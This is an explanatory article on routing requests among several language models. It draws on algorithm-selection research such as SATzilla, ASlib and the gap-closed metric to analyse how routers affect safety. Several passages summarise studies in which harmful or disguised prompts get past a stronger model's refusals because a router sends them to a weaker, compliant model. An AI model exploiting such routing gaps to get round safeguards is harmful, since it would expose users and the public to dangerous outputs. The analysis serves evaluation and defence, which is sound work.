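# Routing requests between AI models: what algorithm selection teaches about a safety-relevant choice

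## What is per-query model routing, and why does it matter for safety?

Per-query model routing is the practice of choosing, for each request, which of several AI models will answer it. Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually run several models that differ in price, speed, capability, and how readily they help with something dangerous. Users can pick a model from a menu, or a component called a router can read each request and pick one for them. The models a router chooses from often share a single product name.

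Routing reached a mass audience in August 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) described GPT-5 as a network of models with a router in front, some weaker and cheaper, others stronger and more expensive. Many users had assumed it was one model. OpenAI later took the router away from free users, according to The Decoder, but cloud companies now sell routing as an ordinary product.

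In the research, a portfolio is the fixed set of models a router can pick from. A selector is any rule that picks one option from a fixed set for each input, so a router is a selector whose options are models.

### One request through a two-model service

Most research on routing deals with a portfolio of two: a strong model, which is more capable and costs more, and a weak model, which is cheaper and less capable. Suppose someone asks such a service how long to boil an egg at high altitude. Before either model receives the question, a small program gives it a score. In the scheme that Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, set out, a scoring function S turns the text x into a number that stands for its complexity, and the router compares that number with a threshold τ:

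$$R(x) = \begin{cases} \text{weak model} & \text{if } S(x) < \tau \\ \text{strong model} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the egg question scores 0.2 and the threshold τ is 0.4, the weak model answers it. A request to find the fault in two thousand lines of code might score 0.8 and go to the strong model. Operators choose τ by scoring a sample of typical traffic and adjusting the threshold until the strong model gets the share of requests they are willing to pay for, perhaps half. Raising τ saves money because fewer requests go to the strong model.

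*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used family of routers in which the score is instead the estimated probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. Both kinds of score predict answer quality rather than danger.

The router that Microsoft sells to developers works the same way but chooses among more models. It analyses the whole request, including earlier turns of the conversation and the descriptions of any tools, estimates which model would give the best result, and sends the request to that model. The reply includes the name of the serving model, the one that produced the answer.

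A cascade makes the decision after the weak model has answered. The weak model answers the egg question, a checker judges the answer, and the service calls the strong model only if the checker finds the answer inadequate. FrugalGPT, an early system of this kind, calls models in order of price and stops at the first acceptable response. A cascade has better information than a router because it has an actual answer to judge. But when a request escalates, the operator pays for at least two answers and the user waits for all of them. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, that production systems often combine routing and cascading.

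In fallback, the user has already chosen a model, and a safety classifier triggers the switch to another. The classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, flags requests or outputs in a restricted area, and another model answers the flagged request. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, a flagged request ends in a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. A fallback resembles a router that scores danger instead of difficulty, but a high score usually sends the request to a less capable model rather than a more capable one.

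### Cost, quality and safety

The oldest commercial motive for routing is cost. Using the strong model for every request wastes money on simple questions, but the weak model gets harder tasks such as coding wrong. In October 2026 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, released a router that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the router's success rate on the company's own benchmark was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, a strong Anthropic model, at a third of the cost. Whether that is a good bargain depends on which requests account for the difference, which an average cannot show. Practitioners have also asked how an assessment of stakes can stay accurate over a long session in which an AI agent takes many steps.

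Routing can also aim at better answers, whatever they cost. No model is best at everything, so a router that matched each query to the right model could outperform every individual model, and Moslem and Kelleher conclude that well-designed systems can do so. Microsoft's *Model router* predicts the quality of each model's answer before any model responds. Its Quality mode picks the model with the highest predicted quality and ignores price. Cost mode picks the cheapest model within roughly 5% or 6% of the best, and the default mode narrows that band to 1% or 2%.

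Safety is the newest of the three purposes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) gives an example. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 5 answers it. Anthropic's reason is that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, while Opus 5 is less skilled in biology.

A more ambitious form of safety routing sends each request to the model least likely to answer it harmfully. In principle, this could make a service safer than any one of its models, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) trained such routers on safety test results and then tried them on categories of harm absent from the training data. In 82% to 91% of cases, the router sent every test request to the same model, the one a developer would have picked from the training averages.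 In those cases, routing was no safer than using that model for every request.

The purposes can also conflict within one router. A service that routes to save money sends requests that look easy to the cheap model, and a dangerous request can look easy because it is short and plainly worded.

### Why safe models do not add up to a safe service

Write h_m(x) for the chance that model m answers request x unsafely, and R(x) for the model that the router chooses. The expected harm of the service is then

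$$\text{expected harm} = \text{average over requests } x \text{ of } h_{R(x)}(x)$$

An ordinary safety evaluation takes one model and averages h_m(x) over a set of test requests. The expected harm of the service also depends on which requests reach which model.

A made-up example shows how much routing can matter for safety. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are dangerous. The strong model answers 10% of the dangerous requests unsafely, and the weak model answers 70% of them unsafely. Both models handle all the harmless requests safely.

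| Rule | Share of all traffic to the weak model | Dangerous requests to the weak model | Expected unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model only | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| Even split at random | 50% | 50 | 40 |
| Even split, dangerous requests look easy | 50% | 90 | 64 |
| Even split, dangerous requests look hard | 50% | 10 | 16 |
| Weak model only | 100% | 100 | 70 |

In the random split, each model receives 50 dangerous requests, and the strong model gives 5 unsafe answers while the weak one gives 35. In the row below it, 90 dangerous requests look easy and go to the weak model, which answers 63 of them unsafely. The strong model adds 1, for a total of 64. An operator who tracked only the bill, the traffic split and the two models' safety scores would see no difference between this service and one with 16 unsafe answers.

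A little algebra isolates the missing piece. Let w(x) be 1 if the weak model gets request x and 0 if the strong model does, and let d(x) be the extra chance of harm from using the weak model on x. Then

$$\text{expected harm} = \overline{h_{\text{strong}}} + \bar{w}\,\bar{d} + \mathrm{Cov}(w, d)$$

where a bar marks an average over requests. Per 10,000 requests, the service in which dangerous requests look easy has 10 + (0.5 × 60) + 24 = 64 unsafe answers. Separate tests of the two models, together with the traffic split, supply the 10 and the 30. The 24 is the covariance, a measure of how far the router steers requests to the weak model exactly where the weak model is worse. Only a test of the router on dangerous requests can reveal it.

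A router can have a higher average rate of unsafe answers than any of its models, even though it can do no worse than the worst model on each request. Suppose model A answers all dangerous chemistry requests unsafely and all dangerous hacking requests safely, and model B does the reverse. With 50 requests of each kind, either model alone gives 50 unsafe answers, while a router over the two could give anywhere from 0 to 100. An upper limit that holds for every router has to assume that the worse model answers each request. For a portfolio with one cheap, compliant model, that limit will usually be too high to be reassuring.

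Real routers sometimes behave like the bad row of the table. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, gave 50 harmful prompts to three open-source routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a small model. Random choice would have sent about half to GPT-4o. One router sent 48%, and the others sent 8% and 4%. Those last two sent all of a set of simple coding problems to GPT-4o, so a general bias toward the cheaper model does not explain their low figures. In these tests, Mistral-7B complied with every harmful prompt, and GPT-4o complied with none of the plainly worded ones. At those rates, the router that sent 4% to GPT-4o would produce about 48 harmful answers to the 50 prompts, compared with about 25 for random choice. The models are old and 50 prompts is a small sample. The direction of the bias also varies between routers. Of two commercial routers on Amazon's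 cloud, one sent 69% of the harmful prompts to its stronger model and the other sent 10%.

Zhang and colleagues tested four routers that chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B on 250 harmful prompts, 200 of them disguised to get past a model's refusals. On its own, GPT-4o answered 10.4% of the prompts harmfully and Mixtral 76%, close to the invented rates above. The routers gave harmful answers to between 40.4% and 45.2%, while choosing a model by coin toss would have given 43.2%. This result looks milder because the experimenters set each router's threshold at the median score of the harmful prompts, so half of those prompts went to each model. An operator would set the threshold using ordinary traffic. For all four routers, the harmful prompts had a lower median score than a standard set of school mathematics problems (0.10 against 0.26 for one router). A threshold at the mathematics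 median would therefore have sent at least half of the harmful prompts to the weak model, and probably many more.

The formula is limited because it treats all unsafe answers as equally harmful. In the example, the weak model is more dangerous because it refuses less. In Anthropic's fallback, the less capable model is safer because its answer would help an attacker less even if it did not refuse. To compare the two cases, h_m(x) must measure expected damage, and nobody has a good way to measure that for rare catastrophes.

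Deployed services add complications that testing single models would miss. Microsoft's router accepts images but chooses a model from the text alone, so it routes a dangerous picture with a bland caption based only on the caption. If a model is temporarily unavailable, the router sends the request to the next most suitable one. Microsoft also adds new models to the current version of the router without changing its version number, so an earlier safety test of that version may have covered a different set of models. When Anthropic's classifier interrupts an answer that is already streaming to the user, the fallback model continues from the partial text, which its own evaluations may never have tested.

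Evaluators can also be wrong about which model they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes evaluators who tried to test Claude Fable 5 and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered some of the prompts in Anthropic's own apps. The coding app recorded the switch in a log separate from the answer, and evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had scored.

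Research on algorithm selection is a useful guide here because researchers have studied the same choice, which of several programs to run on a given problem, since John Rice framed it in 1976. The results are easy to measure because a program either solves the problem in a certain number of seconds or does not, so the field has decades of figures on how much selectors improve performance and how much their mistakes reduce it.

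## How does per-instance algorithm selection work, and how is its success measured?

Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, treated the choice among programs as a mathematical problem in its own right. An instance is one particular case of a general problem. If the problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, each instance is a particular set of cities. Kotthoff (2014), in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems*, calls Rice's basic model very simple. It has a space of instances, a space of algorithms, and a measure of how well each algorithm performs on each instance. The aim is to find a selector, a mapping from instances to algorithms, that gives high performance.

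Almost every modern selector adds a step in between. It reduces the instance x to a list of numbers f(x), called features, and a learned rule s picks the algorithm from those numbers alone. Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues (2015), in *ASlib*, which introduced a public library of selection benchmarks, define the task as optimising an expected value. With the features written out, and with m as a cost such as run time, the task is

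$$\min_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\, m(x,\, s(f(x)))\,\big]$$

where D is the distribution that the instances come from. The expectation ties any claim of success to D, so good results on one kind of instance guarantee nothing on another. The rule must also treat two instances with identical features alike, however differently the algorithms behave on them. Computing f(x) takes time too, and Bischl and colleagues count that time as part of the cost.

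Practical selectors were developed decades after Rice's work, but his formulation is still used. *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* (2026) starts from the same mapping.

### Why no SAT solver is best everywhere

Much of the evidence on selectors comes from the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT. An instance is a logical formula over variables that can each be true or false, and the task is to find values that make the whole formula true or to prove that none exist. Take

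(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

Setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies all three clauses. Trying every combination works for three variables, but 300 variables have more than 10^90 combinations. Engineers translate practical questions, such as whether any input can make a chip design malfunction, into SAT formulas that can have millions of variables.

No known algorithm is fast on every formula, so solvers rely on different shortcuts. Tree-search solvers assign variables one at a time and back up when they reach a contradiction. Local-search solvers start from a complete assignment and keep changing variables to reduce the number of unsatisfied clauses. Local search is very quick on some satisfiable formulas, but the usual versions cannot prove that a formula has no solution.

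In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2008) ran seven strong solvers on 4,811 formulas from past competitions, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per run. At least one solver finished on about 68% of the formulas. The table shows the share of those formulas on which each of three solvers finished.

| Solver | Random formulas | Hand-made puzzles | Industrial problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| March_dl04 | 85% | 80% | 42% |
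| Kcnfs06 | 81% | 33% | 13% |
| Eureka | 40% | 59% | 84% |

March_dl04 had the best average over the whole collection, but it solved half as many industrial problems as Eureka.

Writers often explain this pattern with the no-free-lunch theorem, which says roughly that all search algorithms are equally good when averaged over every possible problem. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) call that explanation incorrect in their survey of the field, *Automated Algorithm Selection*. The theorem applies to completely arbitrary search problems, but the problems people want to solve have compact descriptions and therefore considerable structure. Some papers from 2026 still cite the theorem as motivation. The correction matters in practice because no theorem guarantees that the members of a given portfolio will have different strengths, so someone has to run them to find out.

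### How SATzilla chooses a solver

Xu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia built the selector SATzilla from those seven solvers. Most of the work happens before SATzilla receives a new formula.

The builders first collected formulas that resembled the ones they expected in the 2007 SAT Competition. They looked for solvers that had been best on at least some formulas in earlier competitions, even if their average performance was poor. They discarded the formulas that none of the seven solvers could finish, and split the rest into 40% for training, 30% for tuning and 30% for the final test.

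Xu and colleagues next took the 84 features defined by an earlier project and kept 48 that could be computed quickly enough. Some are simple counts, such as the number of clauses, the number of variables and the ratio between them. Others describe how variables and clauses connect, or how evenly each variable appears in its plain and negated forms. The most elaborate come from running a solver for about a second and recording how far it gets.

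The builders then ran every solver on every training formula and fitted a separate model for each solver to predict its run time. The method was ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients. For a given solver, let y_i be the logarithm of its run time on formula i, and let φ_i be a list of selected features and products of pairs of features. The model chooses weights w to minimise

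$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w^{\top}\phi_i\right)^2 + \delta\,\lVert w \rVert^2$$

with δ set to 0.001. The logarithm matters because run times range from milliseconds to weeks. On a log scale, mistaking 1 second for 10 is as bad as mistaking 100 for 1,000.

When a run hit the time limit, the builders knew only that it would have taken longer than 1,200 seconds. Recording 1,200 would have made slow solvers look faster than they were. Instead, the builders used a first model to estimate how long each interrupted run would have taken, trained a new model on those estimates, and repeated the two steps until the estimates converged.

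Satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas also behave so differently that SATzilla used two models for each solver, one for each kind of formula. A classifier estimated which kind a new formula was, and SATzilla weighted the two models' predictions accordingly. The classifier was right for 94% of random formulas but only 70% of hand-made ones.

Finally, the builders tested subsets of the seven solvers and kept the one that performed best overall. For random formulas, they kept three solvers. Leaving a solver out can help because the predictions are imperfect. If a solver is rarely the best choice, selecting it by mistake may hurt overall performance more than selecting it correctly helps.

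When a new formula arrives, SATzilla first runs one or two pre-solvers for a few seconds, in case the formula is easy. It then computes the formula's features, predicts a run time for each remaining solver, and starts the one with the lowest prediction. If the feature computation fails, a backup solver takes over. In the tests, computing the features took about 3 seconds on average for random formulas and 14 for industrial ones.

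A simpler design would train a classifier to pick the best solver directly. Xu and colleagues objected that such classifiers usually treat all errors as equal, although picking a solver nearly as fast as the best one does little harm. Predicting run times takes into account how much slower a wrong choice would be.

SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze in the 2007 competition, against more than 30 solvers. On the builders' own test set, which mixed all three kinds of formula, it averaged 159 seconds, compared with 389 for March_dl04, its best component solver. The gain was much smaller on industrial problems alone, where a version the team finished after the deadline was about 23% faster than Eureka.

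*Automated Configuration and Selection of SAT Solvers* (Hoos, Hutter and Leyton-Brown, 2021) reports that SATzilla went on to win three gold and two silver medals in 2009. By 2012 it used 31 solvers, 138 features and a new way of choosing between solvers. For each pair of solvers, a model predicted which would be faster, and that prediction counted as a vote. Training penalised each wrong vote in proportion to how much it hurt performance. This version came first in two of the three main tracks and second in the other. In the track for practical applications, it solved 11.8% more formulas than the best conventional solver and 6.5% fewer than a perfect selector over the competing solvers would have.

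Success on this scale caused resentment, because a program assembled from other people's solvers was winning the prizes. From 2013 the SAT competitions excluded entries that explicitly combined more than two component solvers. Researchers studying algorithm selection needed another way to compare their systems, and ASlib provided one. The first ASlib paper covers 17 collections of data from six kinds of problem. Each collection records every algorithm's result on every instance, along with each instance's features, so anyone can test a new selector by looking up results instead of running the solvers.

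### From run times to a score

Researchers compare a selector with two reference points. The single best solver is the portfolio member with the best average performance over all instances, and running it on every instance requires no selector. The virtual best solver is a hypothetical selector that picks the best member for each instance with no computational overhead. No real selector over the same portfolio can beat it.

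The best single solver can fall well short of a perfect choice of solver for each problem. Bischl and colleagues report that in the main application track of the 2014 SAT Competition, the best of 35 solvers, Lingeling, solved 77% of the 300 formulas. A perfect choice among the 35 for each formula would have solved 92%, or about 45 more formulas, without any new solving technique.

Counting solved instances ignores speed, while a plain average of run times doesn't handle unfinished runs well. The usual compromise is penalised average run time (PAR). One version, PAR10, counts every unsolved instance as ten times the time limit. Suppose the limit is 5,000 seconds. One solver finishes 99 formulas in 10 seconds each and times out on the hundredth, while another solves all 100 in 400 seconds each. If the timeout counts as 5,000 seconds, the first solver averages about 60 seconds, far better than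 the second. Under PAR10, the first solver's score rises to about 510, so the slower but more reliable solver ranks higher with 400.

The penalty factor is therefore a judgement about how bad a failure is. Recent SAT competitions have used a factor of 2 with a limit of 5,000 seconds, under which the first solver would win again with a score of 110. The time limit can also change which solver wins. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025) recalculated one competition's results and found that the official winner still won with limits above roughly 1,000 seconds, but the fourth-place solver would have won with shorter ones.

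Given a score for which lower is better, the gap closed by a selector is

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{single best} - \text{selector}}{\text{single best} - \text{virtual best}}$$

A selector scores 0 if it does as well as always running the single best solver, 1 if it makes a perfect choice every time, and below 0 if it does worse than the single best solver. Recent work such as *Unsupervised Multi-kernel Learning for Automated Algorithm Selection* (2026) and *GraphBench* (2025) uses the same measure. *GraphBench* includes run times for eleven modern SAT solvers on 107,866 formulas, and counts a selector's own computing time against it.

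A small example shows what the measure picks up. Two solvers, A and B, run on four instances, and all times are in seconds.

| | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Instance 4 | Mean | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 10 | 10 | 400 | 400 | 205 | −31% |
| Solver B (single best) | 300 | 300 | 20 | 20 | 160 | 0% |
| Virtual best solver | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 100% |
| Selector wrong only on instance 3 | 10 | 10 | 400 | 20 | 110 | 34% |
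| Selector wrong only on instance 1 | 300 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 87.5 | 50% |

Both selectors are right three times out of four, so they have the same accuracy, or share of correct choices. Their scores of 34% and 50% differ only because one selector's mistake, on instance 3, wastes 380 seconds, while the other's, on instance 1, wastes 290.

A selector that made both mistakes would average 182.5 seconds and close −16% of the gap, no better than choosing a solver by coin toss for each instance. It would still choose correctly half the time, as would always choosing solver B. Overheads also count, so if computing the features took 5 seconds per instance, even a selector that made no mistakes would average 20 seconds and close 97% of the gap.

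Gap closed can also make a selector look better than it is. Hoos and colleagues give figures for AutoFolio, a system that automatically tunes the design of a selector, on industrial formulas from 2012. The single best solver's PAR10 score was 1.8 times AutoFolio's, and AutoFolio's was 8.8 times that of the virtual best solver, which represents perfect choices. Those ratios work out to a gap closed of about 47%, which is a real improvement but obscures how far AutoFolio's score remained from the best possible.

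The score also depends on how it is averaged. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) tested a selector for the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 60 seconds per instance and solvers scored by rank, the selector closed 48% of the gap between the overall averages, but 76% when the ratio was computed for each instance and then averaged. The higher figure leaves out instances where the single best solver is already the best choice, because the formula would divide by zero. Those are exactly the instances on which a selector can only do harm. In the four-instance example, the selector that is wrong only on instance 3 would score 100% by this method, because the average omits that instance.

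Some selectors work in two steps, choosing a family of algorithms and then a member of that family. Researchers sometimes score only the choice of family and assume a perfect choice within it. Zhang, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores*, tested this practice on five benchmarks, three of which involve choosing machine-learning methods for tables of data. The assumption inflated the two-step selectors' scores by 1 to 13 points on a scale of 0 to 100. In one benchmark, a two-step selector's lead over an ordinary one shrank from 33 points to 20 when a real rule made the second choice. In two others, the apparent winner changed in at least one comparison.

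### When selection pays

Kerschke and colleagues report that the best selectors for combinatorial problems close between 25% and 96% of the gap. They give two conditions for a large gain. The programs in the portfolio must have different strengths, so that a program that is excellent on some instances is poor on others, and the instances must have features that are quick to compute and distinguish the two groups.

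Bischl and colleagues tried seven standard learning methods on their 17 collections. The best method overall predicted each algorithm's performance with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It closed 65% of the gap on average, but this ranged from 91% on one set of constraint problems to 1% on industrial SAT formulas from 2011. A weaker method, a single decision tree, widened the gap by 50% on random formulas from 2012. Most of the collections came from papers that advocated selection, so these averages are probably higher than one should expect on a new problem.

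Results from outside SAT show how much the first condition matters. *Context-Aware Synthesis of Optimization Pipelines for Warehouse Optimization* (2026) compared strategies for organising work in warehouses. For most distance-based objectives, one robust strategy was close to the best across the whole set of instances, so a selector had little to gain. The clear exception was the Foodmart data set. There, methods that improve a solution by repeated small changes were best on small and medium instances but ran out of time on large ones, where simpler methods did better.

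A more favourable case is the maximum clique problem, the search for the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. The selector in *Instance-Aware Algorithm Selection for Maximum Clique via a Dual-Channel Graph Neural Architecture* (2025) ran about eight times faster than the single best solver, which averaged 201 seconds. The single best solver remained competitive on random networks, but it timed out on 29% of structured ones, compared with 5% for the selector.

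A program's individual ranking is a poor predictor of its value in a portfolio. At the Sparkle SAT Challenge in 2018, the organisers combined the submitted solvers into one selector and measured how much each contributed. Hoos and colleagues report that the solver that ranked last on its own contributed more than five times as much as the one that ranked third. This is probably because a strong solver adds little if another already succeeds on the same formulas. Bischl and colleagues found similar redundancy in their data. For random formulas from 2012, a selector restricted to 2 of the 31 available solvers did slightly better than one with all 31.

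The second condition is harder to check in advance. Designers can measure the gap between the single best and virtual best solvers once they have run every solver, and *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) treats a large gap as strong motivation for building a selector. But the gap measures only what perfect choices would gain. On the industrial formulas from 2011, none of the seven methods closed more than 15% of the gap, even with 18 solvers to choose from.

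When features help, a few are usually enough. Bischl and colleagues found that using three to nine features per collection gave better scores than using the full sets, which had as many as 193. They scored the small sets on the same data they had used to choose them, so the improvement may be overstated, but the small number is consistent with earlier findings.

A selector may be unable to close even a large gap if the features don't distinguish the instances. In the four-instance example, the gap is 145 seconds whatever the features are. If all four instances had identical features, any fixed rule based on those features would send them all to the same solver. The best such rule would always pick solver B and close none of the gap.

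## How do algorithm selectors fail, and what did their designers do about it?

Features that identify the right solver don't help if computing them takes longer than solving the problem. SATzilla's builders planned for this from the start, and later work has documented at least five other ways selectors, or the tests of them, go wrong.

### Slow or missing features

SATzilla's features took as long as 1,200 seconds to compute for some industrial formulas, which was the entire time allowed for solving. Xu and colleagues therefore stopped the computation after 60 seconds, a limit it reached on 19% of the industrial formulas.

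Pre-solvers solved many easy formulas before SATzilla computed their features. March_dl04 solved 48% of the random formulas within five seconds, and a local-search solver solved 29% of the remainder in two more. If computing a formula's features timed out, SATzilla used a backup solver. For the version that handled all kinds of formula, the designers chose Eureka over March_dl04, the best single solver overall, because Eureka did better on the formulas that would reach the backup.

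Waiting 60 seconds to learn that the features are unavailable wastes time. *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) describes a later version that first reads a few features that are very quick to compute, such as the number of variables. A classifier uses these to predict whether computing the full set would take more than 500 seconds, a tenth of the time limit. If so, the backup starts immediately. On formulas from practical applications, the backup ran about 10% of the time and solved more than four in five of the formulas it received.

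Slow features remained a problem. Kashgarani and Kotthoff (2021), in *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?*, could not compute SATzilla's features within two hours for 19 of 400 formulas from the 2018 SAT Competition, although the competition gave solvers less than an hour and a half. They left those formulas out of their experiment, but a selector in everyday use still has to choose a solver for them.

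Running every solver at once and stopping when the first one finishes avoids the need for features. In theory this matches the virtual best solver. Kashgarani and Kotthoff tried it on a machine with 32 processor cores and found that the solvers slowed one another down by competing for memory. The share of runs that timed out rose from 47% with one solver at a time to 86% with 32. Taking the best of the 32 on each formula gave a PAR10 score of 21,674, worse than the 12,588 for a selector that ran one solver. With ten solvers in parallel the two approaches nearly tied, but that result assumes someone knew which ten to run.

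### Training that treats all mistakes alike

The right choice is crucial on an instance where all but one solver time out, as Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, point out, but a classifier that treats all errors as equal ignores this. The pairwise voting that SATzilla adopted in 2011 corrected for it by giving training formula q, for each pair of solvers i and j, the weight

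$$w_q = |P(q,i) - P(q,j)|$$

where P measures performance. If two solvers take 10 and 12 seconds, the formula has a weight of 2. If they take 10 and 5,000 seconds, the weight is 4,990, so that one formula counts as much in training as 2,495 of the first kind.

The 2011 version solved 75.3% of the application formulas from the 2011 SAT Competition. The 2009 design, retrained on the same data, solved 70.3%, slightly less than the best single solver's 71.7%. The improvement over the 2009 design was 3 points on hand-made formulas and half a point on random ones. Some of the improvement may not come from the weights, because the 2009 design already took the size of a mistake into account by predicting run times, and the new one also replaced regression with decision trees.

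The weights probably matter less where mistakes differ less in severity. Kostovska, Jankovic and colleagues compared selectors for finding the lowest value of a mathematical function in *Comparing Algorithm Selection Approaches on Black-Box Optimization Problems* (2023). Ordinary classifiers roughly matched or slightly outperformed models that predicted each algorithm's result. Kostovska and colleagues concluded that researchers should worry less about the learning method and more about training sets and the effort needed to compute features.

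SATzilla's builders also worried about choosing a local-search solver for a formula with no solution, because the solver would use up all the available time without finding an answer. Early versions of SATzilla therefore left these solvers out of the main portfolio. Xu and colleagues later trained the models to predict a competition score instead of a run time. A solver that fails scores zero, which the models can learn like any other result, so local-search solvers could then join the portfolio.

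### Problems unlike the training set

Kotthoff thinks even a good selector is unlikely to be found if the training sample is unrepresentative. *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* (Petelin, 2025) used features designed to be useless to show that a careless test can miss this problem entirely.

The experiment used a standard benchmark of 24 mathematical functions, each in 15 versions that were mostly shifted copies of one another. The task was to rank five optimisation algorithms on each version. Petelin built the useless features by sampling a function's values, applying arbitrary operations such as taking the sine, and averaging the results. These averages don't depend on where each value was sampled, so they contain little information about the function's shape, but they help identify which of the 24 functions it is.

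When the test set contained new versions of functions from the training set, the useless features seemed to work very well. The selector that used them ranked 13% of algorithm pairs in the wrong order, compared with 10% for a selector that used an established set of features and about 30% for a fixed ranking based on averages. A selector that received only the function's label did best, with 5%. When Petelin then held out entire functions, every selector, including the one with the established features, did about as well as the fixed ranking.

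The first remedy is therefore to test a selector on whole classes of problem held out of its training, which shows whether it has learned anything that transfers. Kostovska and colleagues appear to have held out versions of functions rather than whole functions, so the large gains they report over the single best solver may not extend to new functions. *RF+clust for Leave-One-Problem-Out Performance Prediction* (2023) describes an earlier selector that came close to the best possible choice for each function on the same benchmark, but whose results did not carry over directly to another.

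A second remedy is to collect training instances that match the intended use. *Impact of Training Instance Selection on Automated Algorithm Selection Models* (2024) reports that selectors trained on a matching distribution tend to do much better, and that a larger training set can reduce the harm from a mismatch. But each extra instance requires more runs of every algorithm, and practitioners often don't know what problems they will face. Competition data are a poor guide because, as Bischl and colleagues note, organisers favour instances that are hard for current solvers, while everyday work includes many easy ones.

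### Portfolio members that add nothing

Adding a solver can only improve the virtual best solver, but it gives a real selector another way to be wrong. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, worked out how serious this can be. They studied portfolios made of different settings of one algorithm, where the designer uses the same training set to choose the settings and to train the selector. In the worst case, the difference between performance in training and performance on new instances is roughly

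$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \kappa}{N}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the number of settings in the portfolio, d measures the complexity of the selector, and N is the number of training instances. Even for a very simple selector, doubling a large portfolio can require about twice as much training data to keep this difference the same. In their experiments with integer programming, performance on the training set kept improving as the portfolio grew, while performance on new instances eventually got worse.

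Designers therefore need to know which solvers are worth keeping. Xu and colleagues proposed measuring each solver's marginal contribution, the share of formulas the selector solves with that solver included minus the share it solves with that solver removed. In the hand-made category of the 2011 competition, a solver called Sol ranked 11th of 24 but had a marginal contribution of 8.1%. The winner of the application category contributed only 0.4%. Two solvers in the study had negative contributions, so SATzilla did slightly better without them.

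How often a selector uses a solver is a poor measure of that solver's marginal contribution. EagleUP solved about half of the random formulas that SATzilla solved, mostly as a pre-solver. Its marginal contribution was only 2.2%, because other local-search solvers could solve nearly all of the same formulas.

Marginal contribution undervalues solvers that are near-copies of each other. Two variants of the solver March had almost identical run times, and removing either one lowered SATzilla's performance by at most 0.2%, while removing both lowered it by 4%. A designer who dropped every solver with a low marginal contribution would have removed both. In *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues propose a measure from game theory that averages a solver's contribution over every order in which the portfolio could be assembled. If two identical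 solvers are the only ones that can solve a certain ten formulas, each has a marginal contribution of zero but gets credit for five under this measure.

### A virtual best solver that is too good

Researchers usually compute the virtual best solver by running every solver once on each instance and taking the fastest time. Many solvers make random choices, so their times vary from run to run. The fastest time therefore depends partly on luck, which no selector can predict.

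Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, illustrate this with a portfolio of identical copies of one solver. Suppose its run times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 700 seconds. The fastest of n independent runs then averages

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(X_1, \dots, X_n)] = \frac{700}{n}$$

seconds. With ten copies, the virtual best solver appears to take 70 seconds, although any selector over those copies would average 700.

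To measure the effect, Cameron and colleagues ran 21 randomised solvers 50 times each on 50 random formulas. The usual method gave the virtual best solver a PAR10 score of 5,961. Choosing the solver with the best average for each formula gave 8,367, and the single best solver scored 21,350. Even a selector that always made the best possible choice would therefore have seemed to close only 84% of the gap between the single best solver and the virtual best solver, because the rest of the gap was illusory.

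The remedy is to repeat the runs and define the virtual best solver by expected performance, as *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (2020) does. Repetition takes a lot of computation, and this one experiment used almost eight years of processor time. It is also unnecessary for many portfolios. Randomised solvers made up 81% of the virtual best solver's choices on random formulas but only 4% on application formulas.

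This bias helps explain the poor results on random formulas from 2012, where one standard method widened the gap by half. On that collection, most entrants in the 2015 selection competition did no better than the single best solver. Lindauer and colleagues think the main reason was noise, since the data came from single runs of highly randomised solvers. They advised against using the collection and planned to remove it from ASlib.

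### Winners that lose elsewhere

Lindauer and colleagues describe two competitions that tested selectors on ASlib data from several fields. In 2015, entrants submitted programs, and the organisers trained them for up to 12 hours on each dataset. In 2017, entrants trained their own selectors and submitted only the selectors' choices for the test instances.

| | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 8, from 4 groups | 8, from 4 groups |
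| Collections of data | 13, all public beforehand | 11, of which 8 were new |
| What counted as performance | Run time in all 13 | Run time in 8, solution quality in 3 |
| Splits into training and test data | 10 | 1 |
| Winner | zilla | ASAP.v2 |
| Gap closed by the winner (PAR10) | 66% | 62% |
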